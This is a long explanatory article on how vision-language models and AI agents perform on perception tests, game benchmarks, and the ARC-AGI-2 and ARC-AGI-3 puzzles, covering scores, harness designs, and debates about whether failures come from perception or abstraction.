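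*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's prior knowledge can override what a picture shows. The researchers used 197 pairs of pictures from the test by Vo and colleagues, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. The researchers then put probes at every layer of the language model and examined cases in which it had given the familiar count. In 50 percent of those cases, a probe at an intermediate layer favored the true count before the late layers shifted to the familiar one. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the figure was 62.5 percent.

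A further experiment tested whether the late layers affect the answer or only reflect it. While the smaller model processed an ordinary picture, Zhou and colleagues replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the altered picture. Replacing an early layer's state changed almost nothing, but replacing a late layer's state shifted the model toward the altered count. For that model, then, the evidence for the override comes from its internal states as well as its behavior. In the remaining cases, the true count never became clearly readable, so the encoder may have missed the extra leg.

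Zhou and colleagues also showed that such weaknesses can go unnoticed in ordinary tests. They blurred pictures step by step until the outlines of objects disappeared. On RePOPE, a test of whether a named object is in a picture, about half the answers never changed. More than 90 percent of those answers were correct, so a model can evidently score well on this test without seeing much.

In *Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of an agent that plays *Pac-Man*, the vision part of the model mattered more than the language part. With the language part frozen and the vision part trained on mazes of one size, the model read the whole map correctly on 48.2 percent of 531 screens. Training the vision part on mazes of several sizes raised this to 75.5 percent, and training the language part afterwards added only 5 percentage points. Reading a whole map correctly is a severe test, however, because a model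 that reads 99.9 percent of squares correctly, with errors falling at random, would read a map of 25 by 21 squares perfectly only about 59 percent of the time.

If the picture contains a detail that the model isn't using, letting the model crop the picture or zoom in should help. Spacing out the circles, masking the background and increasing attention to an object each do part of what a crop does, and each improved the answers. But in those experiments, the researchers chose where the model should look. Vo and colleagues found that models with their own tools used them too little, apparently because of overconfidence.

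### The same game as picture and as text

A game allows a more direct test because its program stores the exact position of everything on the screen. A harness can give the model those positions as text, and the change in score suggests how much of the model's difficulty came from reading the screen.

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on several games, first with the state of the game described in words and then with a picture added. With the picture, GPT-4o's average progress fell from 32.3 to 22.6 percent, and that of Meta's Llama 3.2 90B fell from 27.3 to 21.0 percent. Both models still had the full description, so the picture seems to have interfered with their play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average progress rose from 32.6 to 35.5 percent.

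The text-only average covers six games, but the average with pictures covers only five, because *TextWorld* has no pictures. This explains an apparent gain by Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 21.0 to 25.8 percent. Gemini had scored zero on *TextWorld* because Google's safety filter blocked the game. If the average gives each game equal weight, Gemini's text score on the other five was about 25.2 percent, so the pictures made almost no difference. Part of GPT-4o's fall may have the same cause, since it was among the best models at *TextWorld*.

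Later comparisons also favor text, but not for every model. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10 percent of spatial puzzles from text alone and 2.8 percent when it also had pictures. *VisGym* (2026) presented four tasks either as images or as diagrams made of keyboard characters. GPT-5 was often three to four times as successful with the characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the characters on one task, worse on another and about the same on the other two, while open-weight models did badly with both formats.

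*lmgame-Bench* (2025) has the most useful design because it switches vision help and memory help on and off separately. Vision help replaces the screenshot with a list of objects and their coordinates, such as a box at (2,3). Memory help supplies recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. The table gives average scores over three runs of *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and *2048*, in which players merge numbered tiles. Random play scores 0 in *Sokoban* and about 100 in *2048*.

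| Game and model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and memory | Text layout | Text layout and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| *Sokoban*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| *Sokoban*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| *Sokoban*, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *2048*, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| *2048*, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

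In *Sokoban*, giving o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro the board as text multiplied their scores by four and six respectively, while adding only memory did not improve them. Reading the screen was clearly a large part of the difficulty for these two models. GPT-4o scored zero in all four conditions, but it may also have misread the screen, since a model that both misreads the board and plans badly may keep scoring zero until both problems are fixed.

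In *2048*, GPT-4o gained almost nothing from text and a great deal from memory, but even with memory it played only slightly better than random. Memory may not account for all of that gain, because a stronger model, o3, wrote the lessons, which could have contained advice as well as reminders.

Text helps less when the harness has no exact record to pass on. For *Super Mario Bros.*, *lmgame-Bench* used o3 to describe the screen, and these descriptions made less difference there. They can contain o3's visual mistakes, and a description of a moving enemy may be out of date by the time Mario jumps.

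Text can also make a game easier to learn. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents on two puzzles and two games, with pictures alone or with pictures and captions. Captions improved learning in all four. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the agent made little progress from pictures alone but quickly came close to the best possible score with captions.

Results from raw screens alone are harder to interpret. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, giving them only the screen and a general description of the goals and controls. The best models completed 0.48 percent of the test, and 1.6 percent of a lighter version in which the game paused while the model was working. Slow responses were part of the problem. Without a text version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the remaining failure was due to vision.

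The benefit of replacing images with text varied by model. It closed most of the gap between two stronger models and their own best *Sokoban* scores, but helped weaker models very little. In *NetHack*, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, no model in *BALROG* got further than about 1.5 percent, even with the game state described in words. A better image encoder wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's frequent deaths there from eating rotten food, which it correctly called dangerous when asked.

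### From one screen to a long run

A test on a single picture shows whether a model can read that picture, and adding probes can suggest why it fails. An agent stuck for hours has looked at the same place hundreds of times, so it should have had many chances to correct a mistake. Random misreading can waste moves, but it can't by itself keep an agent in one room all day. An agent that overlooked a door half the time, at random, would miss it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

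For vision to do that, the agent has to make the same mistake every time. Prior knowledge can cause this, because a tile that looks like decoration on one visit will look like decoration on the next. The floor switch that held up Claude in *Pokémon* may have been such a case. But the agent must also fail to question what it sees. A person who had tried every visible exit would begin to doubt what they were seeing, and an agent with a record of its failed attempts could do the same. Whether it does depends on what the harness keeps and how the model plans, and a test with one picture and one answer doesn't measure either of these.

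A misreading can also cause mistakes after the screen has changed. If an agent mistakes a dead end for an exit and writes that in its notes, it may act on the note much later, when better vision would no longer help. To trace such a failure, researchers would have to save what the model took each screen to contain throughout the run and compare it with the game's own record. *Where It Breaks* takes a step in this direction by training the *Pac-Man* agent's vision first, then holding it fixed while comparing different ways of choosing moves.

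## Static grid puzzles and the ARC-AGI-2 scores

In a grid puzzle, nothing moves, and the solver sees everything at once and gives a single answer. A model that fails can hardly have forgotten an earlier screen or lost track of its task over thousands of steps. The remaining explanations are poor perception and a lack of general ability, and researchers disagree about which kept AI scores so low in early 2025.

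François Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle begins with a few demonstrations, typically three, that each show a grid of colored cells before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colors, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and that every puzzle follows a different rule so that nobody can prepare for it.

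### A puzzle with two possible rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a puzzle in which the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. In a simple version, the first demonstration might have four shapes, from top to bottom: a short red bar, a large blue square, a large green cross and a yellow dot. The output keeps only the square and the cross. In the second demonstration, a gray dot at the top and a short orange bar at the bottom disappear, and the large shapes between them stay. The test grid has a large square at the top, two dots in the middle and a large cross at the bottom. The right answer keeps only the two dots.

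But "remove the two smallest shapes" also fits both demonstrations. On the test grid, that rule removes the dots and keeps the square and the cross, which is exactly wrong. To solve the puzzle, the solver therefore has to choose, from the rules that fit, the one a person would find natural.

People see the grids as pictures, but language models usually receive them as rows of digits, with 0 for the background, 3 for green and so on. The digits are arbitrary labels that people never see, but a model can base a rule on them.

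### A harder set, and how people did on it

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025, according to its *Blog*. The new set kept the format, but its puzzles were more complex and their rules were harder to generalize from the demonstrations. Scoring uses two groups of 120 puzzles each. The semi-private set is not public, but it is given to commercial models during official tests, so it could leak. The private set stays on the competition's own system.

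The 100 percent human score that ARC Prize often cites means, for ARC-AGI-2, that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, because the foundation discarded the rest. Between two and ten members of the public without special training tried each puzzle, so one that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify. The average test-taker scored 60 percent, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The fair comparison in early 2025 was therefore between that 60 percent and the best AI system's score of less than 5 percent.

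### From under 5 percent to over 90

ARC Prize scores commercial models on the semi-private set. It also holds an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Contest entries are tested on the private set and must run offline with limited computing power. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the contest's target as 85 percent.

In 2025 nobody came close to that target. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 percent for a system that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro. On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's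 award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. 2026 was the final year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest.

| Date | System | Test set | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Private | 24.03 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Semi-private | 54 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Semi-private | 89.2 |
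| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Semi-private | 92.5 |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 90.4 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | Private | 91.25 |

Small differences in the table mean little. With 120 puzzles, each puzzle counts for about 0.8 points, so GPT-5.6 was ahead of Claude Opus 5 by only two or three puzzles. Chen's score doesn't show that the winning system was better than Opus 5, because the two solved different puzzles under different rules. The improvement hasn't reached every model. ARC Prize lists a score of 1.9 percent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in October 2026.

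### Longer reasoning, program loops and training on the spot

One method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. It writes out a possible rule, tries it on the demonstrations and starts again if the rule doesn't fit. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version made to think longer, used 138,000. The lower figure shows that the puzzle didn't need the extra reasoning. Extra reasoning also raised scores only slightly near the top of the effort range. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 88.3 percent at the model's "High" setting and 90.4 percent at "Max".

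A second method puts this trial and error into a program outside the model. Poetiq's harness has the model write code that turns each demonstration's input into its output. The harness runs the code, checks the results and sends errors back for the model to fix. It then combines several independent attempts. The method suits grid puzzles unusually well because the demonstrations come with their answers, so a program can check each attempt immediately. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. The check can't catch every wrong rule. In the example above, code that removes the two smallest shapes would pass both demonstrations.

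Such a search can work without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that looks for the shortest rules that fit, and solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The program and NVARC's system together scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, more than NVARC's winning score, so the two evidently solved some different puzzles.

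The third method, test-time training, changes the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that stay fixed in ordinary use. The system makes practice examples from a puzzle's demonstrations, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colors, and trains on them before answering. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, combined this with a large supply of artificial puzzles. According to NVIDIA, the team used a model with only 4 billion parameters.

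CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, takes the idea furthest. It trains a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on a single puzzle, then uses it to answer that puzzle. It solved 20 percent of an ARC-AGI-1 test set and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but each network was trained only on the puzzle it answered, so at least some of the puzzles can be solved without stored knowledge. Faisal reports that by 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

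In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to accurate systems, while efficient ones still needed new scientific ideas. Their view on accuracy held up well, but their view on efficiency is harder to assess. Chen's system ran within the contest's computing limits, which is one kind of efficiency, but Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much knowledge and practice a system needs, not the amount of computation it uses.

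### Abstraction or perception?

Many researchers took the low scores as evidence that models were bad at abstraction, which means finding the general idea behind a few examples. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) tested the text and image versions of GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the ARC format, and concluded that neither had robust abstraction abilities at a human level.

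Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that the puzzles mostly test perception. They point out that people also find the puzzles much harder as lists of digits than as pictures. A person looking at the picture sees a green cross at once, without having to find it among hundreds of numbers.

To separate the two abilities, they split the task into two stages. In the first, a model described each picture in words, seeing only one at a time so that it couldn't compare an input with its output and include the rule in the description. In the second, a model received the pictures and descriptions, worked out the rule and answered. With GPT-4o in both stages, accuracy on Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles on five-by-five grids, rose from 8.05 to 20.13 percent. The same design raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62 to 73 percent on a test of classifying line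 drawings.

They also gave a weak model a stronger model's descriptions of the pictures. On ACRE, a test of working out which objects switch on a light, the small model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22 percent alone, 34.5 percent with its own descriptions and 82.5 percent with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's own score was 93 percent, so most of the gap between the two models on that test came from how well they described the pictures.

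The results for the grid puzzles are less one-sided. Wang and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles and recorded the first mistake in each failure. Working from the pictures, GPT-4o got 6 right, misperceived something in 39 and reasoned badly in 5. With descriptions, it got 13 right, misperceived something in 24 and reasoned badly in 13. Perception failures fell by 15, but correct answers rose by only 7 because reasoning failures rose by 8. Recording only the first mistake had hidden these reasoning failures, since a model that misreads the grid gets no fair test of whether it can find the rule.

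It is also unclear how much of the abstraction the descriptions supplied. The model was instructed to look for objects, colors and shapes, as a person would. Dividing a grid into the right objects is arguably already part of abstraction, since it makes the rule much easier to see.

A bigger difficulty is that the experiment used pictures. Beger and colleagues report that nearly all ARC evaluations, including the prize contests, use digits, though Wang and colleagues state that most frontier models take these tests as vision-language models. Chollet and colleagues' account of their own test program supports Beger. A model's trouble with pictures can't directly explain a low score on a test without any. Finding shapes in rows of digits is a different problem, which Wang's experiment didn't measure.

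Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) offer another argument for perception in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*. They drew the grids on a canvas and trained an image-processing network on ARC puzzles alone, with further training at test time. It scored 60.4 percent on ARC-AGI-1, about as well as an average person. This shows that a network built for images can learn the puzzles without language, but it doesn't explain why language models had failed them. A network trained only on these puzzles is also poor evidence about general ability.

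The drop between the two ARC sets is hard to explain by perception alone. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 88 percent at high effort. A few months later, no system on the public leaderboard exceeded 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which used the same format. A model that could read the first set's grids well enough to solve most of them should have been able to read many of the second set's. The newer grids may have been busier, but the likelier reason for most of the drop is that the rules were harder, as the designers intended.

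### The intended rule or a shortcut

A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. Beger and colleagues therefore asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give both an output grid and their rule in words for each of the 480 ConceptARC tasks. The researchers then judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong. In more than 90 percent of the cases they checked, the grid matched the stated rule, so the rules are reasonable evidence of how the models got their answers.

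On the puzzle whose rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Claude stated the rule correctly. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number representing their color, and removed the first two. This rule fit the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every demonstration.

With digits as input, o3 solved 77.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 73 percent for people. When o3 could also run code, about 27 percent of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People also worked from pictures, so they couldn't have used the color numbers as a shortcut.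 Nobody has checked what rules people would find if they worked from digits.

With pictures as input, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6 percent. When it could run code, which it used to analyze the images, its accuracy rose to 29.2 percent, though it stated the intended rule on 40 percent of the tasks. Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5 percent but got only 5.8 percent of the grids right. One common error was misjudging the size of the grid. Scores therefore understated the models' ability at abstraction when the input was pictures and overstated it when the input was digits. Both sides of the dispute can cite this experiment, depending on which input they mean.

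In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested models for shortcuts by generating 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. A shortcut that happens to work on one grid will probably fail on another. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly downloadable models they tested, got 63.48 percent of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the tasks.

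This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it sounds, because small slips would have a similar effect. A model that always found the right rule but made a random slip on one grid in ten would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). If a model that got 63 percent of grids right had the same chance on every grid, it would get all ten right on about 1 percent of tasks. A result well above that would suggest that the models had found a reliable rule for some tasks and not for others.

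The researchers also looked at the models' internal numbers. Tasks clustered by what happens to the objects, such as moving, removing or recoloring them, even when the rules were otherwise quite different. The concepts the designers had in mind, such as inside and outside, mattered less to the clustering. The models had evidently formed abstractions, though not always the ones the puzzles were meant to test. This diagnosis is milder than the one from 2023, and the models studied were well behind the best of 2026.

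### Practice with the format

High scores are also less impressive if a model has practiced on very similar puzzles. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues found this in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC does use 3 for green and 6 for magenta, but the test program had sent the model only digits and had mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The model must have recognized the format and known its color code, which strongly suggests that its training data included a good deal of ARC material.

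A model could learn the color code from articles about the puzzles without knowing the answers. Chollet and colleagues worry about a subtler kind of overfitting. If the public puzzles resemble the hidden ones closely enough, a model trained heavily on the public ones will do well on the hidden ones without having seen them. They believe this has happened with both ARC sets, but can't tell whether the companies intended it or how much it raised the scores. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues also suggest that models have overfitted to the standard digits, and that their scores therefore overstate how well they would do if the same grids used another code.

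Leaked answers are unlikely to explain Chen's 91.25 percent, because the contest used the private set and the system ran offline. Practice on similar puzzles could have contributed, since contestants can generate as many as they like, as NVARC did. Answers from the semi-private set may have leaked to the commercial models, but the contest result shows that a system can reach 90 percent without a leak.

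How much to discount the scores depends on what they are used to claim. Systems in late 2026 can solve new puzzles of this kind more reliably than the average person, and neither the color code nor the practice undermines that. The scores are much weaker evidence that these systems can learn an unfamiliar kind of rule from a few examples, as people do. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the grids and 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's games without instructions, although the harness accounted for part of the second score. If the grids measured only abstraction, shuffling the digits that stand for the colors should make almost no difference to a model's results. This would be easy to test on the models that now score above 90 percent.

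## Puzzle games without instructions and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

The games in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, come with no rules and, unlike grid puzzles, no worked examples to show what kind of answer to look for. The player gets a picture and a few controls, and has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

### Learning a game by playing it

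The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo an action and click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model's instructions state that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn.

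Each game has at least six levels, played in order. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player should have learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys or flowers, and even conventions such as green for "go". As in the grid puzzles, a player should need only basic ideas, which here include simple physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose. To check that every game was new, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

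In *ka59*, one of 25 public games, level 1 has two characters and two target outlines. A new player has to discover that both characters can be controlled, one at a time, and that they should go to the outlines. Level 2 also requires matching shapes and pushing, so a player who finished level 1 without understanding the controls is likely to get stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that three of the ten people who tried *ka59* never finished level 1, and two more stopped at level 2. The other five completed at least five of the seven levels, and three of them finished the game. Another public game, *tu93*, is a maze with guards to fight and moving patrols.

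### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent uses with a human baseline. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves that affect the game count. For each level the agent completes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

The ratio can't exceed 1.15, and a level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. (Squaring 1.15 gives 132 percent, but the paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115 percent.) The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so high scores on early levels can't make up for levels the agent doesn't complete. The final score is the average over all games.

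Suppose a game has five levels, and the baseline is 10 actions for level 1, 20 for level 2 and 30 for level 3. An agent takes 10, 40 and 60 actions, then gets stuck on level 4. Its level scores are 100, 25, 25, 0 and 0 percent. The weights add up to 15, so its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 25) ÷ 15, or 15 percent. If it had matched the baseline on the first three levels, it would have scored 40 percent. An agent that finished all five levels but took twice as many actions as the baseline on each would score 25 percent.

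An agent can therefore score near zero despite some success. In a seven-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1 out of a total of 28, so completing it at the human pace earns only 3.6 percent. An agent that did only this, in one game out of seven, would score about 0.5 percent overall.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible, because finishing that slowly would earn at most 4 percent of the level's credit. But levels come in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to do better on levels 3 to 5.

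The baseline was originally the second-best player's count on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player, partly because a lucky early choice could decide the second-best count. That month's technical paper uses the "upper-median" player, who is the slower of the middle two when an even number of people completed the level and the ordinary median when the number is odd. ARC Prize's September post on GPT-6 Astra refers only to the median. More importantly, both definitions leave out everyone who failed the level.

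### The human testers

ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 each for a 90-minute session at a test center in San Francisco, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, and after 20 minutes on a game the testers asked them to wrap up. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games, of which 135 are in the final set, though ARC Prize's account of the study gives 458 participants. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two completed every level.

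As with the grid puzzles, the average person did not achieve the human score of 100 percent. ARC Prize's figures for the public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent, and these games are meant to be easier than the private ones. Everyone who tried *r11l* finished it, but only two of 14 people finished *bp35*.

The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between "100 percent" for humans and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organizers had chosen a measure bound to give the result they wanted. The complaint about the human figure is justified, but AI scores in March 2026 were still far below the 48 percent that OpenAI estimated for the average tester.

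### Under 1 percent at launch

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 percent, GPT-5.4 0.20 percent and Grok 4.20 0.10 percent. A much simpler system from Tufa Labs had scored 12.58 percent in a preview contest in 2025, though on only three hidden games. Tufa Labs trained a small image-processing network to predict which actions would change the picture, and used it to explore as widely as possible. The system scored mostly by finding winning moves by chance.

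ARC Prize argues that the models' failures did not come from trouble reading the screen. It cites tests with a harness from Duke University that let a model run code to search and process its record of the game. On a variant of the public game *tr87*, Opus 4.6 scored zero without the harness and 97.1 percent with it, so it could evidently get what it needed from the frames. On *bp35*, it scored zero with or without the harness. The *tr87* result is good evidence about that game, but code that processes a grid can help a model read the grid as well as remember it. The cause of the failure on *bp35* remains unclear.

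GPT-5.5 officially scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives examples of the three recurring errors behind these low scores. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common error was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In *cd82*, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown at the top left. By its sixth step, Opus had seen one action turn the container and another apply paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

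The models also mistook the new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated *ls20*, which depends on key combinations, as *Breakout*, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. In other runs, models took the games for *Tetris*, *Pong* or *Sokoban*. A slight resemblance was enough to make a model use its moves testing another game's rules. The games avoided familiar symbols, but this evidently did not stop the models from relying on what they already knew.

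The third error was to complete a level without learning the game. Opus finished level 1 of *ka59* in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported the character it was controlling. On level 2, it turned the mistake into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered. Its score for the game was 2.04 percent. By the formula, this implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for level 1, so Opus used only about a third more actions than the baseline on that level.

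The two models also went wrong in different ways. In *ar25*, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but kept considering other games instead of committing to it. Opus tended to settle on a theory too soon and act on it. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, which would explain GPT-5.5's indecision. Opus's mistake in *ka59* is harder to blame on lost memory, because Opus held on to its wrong idea. However, GPT-5.5 didn't show its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize studied it in separate runs that asked for more explanation.

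These errors suggest that the models weren't checking their theories against what happened. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that made them check. The model writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against the record of past moves, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the harness scored 98.98 percent on the public games. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5 percent in the official test, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

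The comparison exaggerates the effect, because Zeng and colleagues used easier games and reran the worst ones with the second model, keeping the better score. Harness designers can also study the public games. Still, such a high score is hard to explain if the models could not work out unfamiliar rules.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness adds the two settings from OpenAI's experiment, retained reasoning and compaction. The Standard harness is the harder test, and ARC Prize prefers it for comparing models because it treats all companies' models alike.

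The best score under the basic official conditions was 0.50 percent in March. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78 percent on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.16 percent on July 24. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness.

The models were not all tested under exactly the same conditions. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, which may have helped later models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface with fewer features. The gap between 7.78 and 30.16 percent may therefore partly reflect a difference in interfaces. A change of wording is unlikely to explain a rise as large as the one from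 under 1 to over 60 percent.

By November, ARC Prize listed scores of 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2, without saying which harness the models used. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 used the Provider Adapter, so its score can't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7 percent. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest for systems built specially for these games, with a score of 72.56 percent.

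Astra's score in the Standard harness fell from 62.7 percent at the highest reasoning setting to 17.5 percent at "low", but was 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One possibility is that a model with no hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. In the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps both the hidden reasoning and the visible reply, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting.

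### Compact notes

Astra's notes impressed ARC Prize most about its play in the Standard harness. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and held more information. It invented a shorthand for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, identified by their color numbers, in the right order.

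Notes like these suit the Standard harness, where a model loses whatever it leaves out of them. They may also help it reason, since a rule written in symbols is easier to apply and check than a loose description. But good notes could equally result from understanding the game, because a player has to know which facts matter before writing them down. Nobody has given Astra's notes to a weaker model to see how far it would get.

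Astra was also tested with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. In the maze game *tu93*, it wrote separate programs to find routes, represent the rules of combat, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. Opus 4.7 did no such checking when it carried its false theory into level 2 of *ka59*. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs are weak evidence of how Astra compares with people.

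### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI systems, since even a system that could finish a game might need many more moves than a person to find out how it worked.

ARC Prize accepts that this part of its forecast was wrong for frontier models, though it still holds for brute-force search systems. It now sees that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood a game, and that when a model fails, it usually hasn't understood the game. This fits the recorded runs from the spring, in which Opus could complete a level at nearly human speed even by following a wrong theory.

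The comparison favors the model in some ways. People earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing extra for using few moves, and they had about 20 minutes, so it often made more sense for them to press a key and see what happened than to stop and think. Astra could reason at length before each move, and none of that reasoning counted against its score. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of each game than the typical successful player, but not that it needed less thought. Astra was also more expensive. Its best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,100 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

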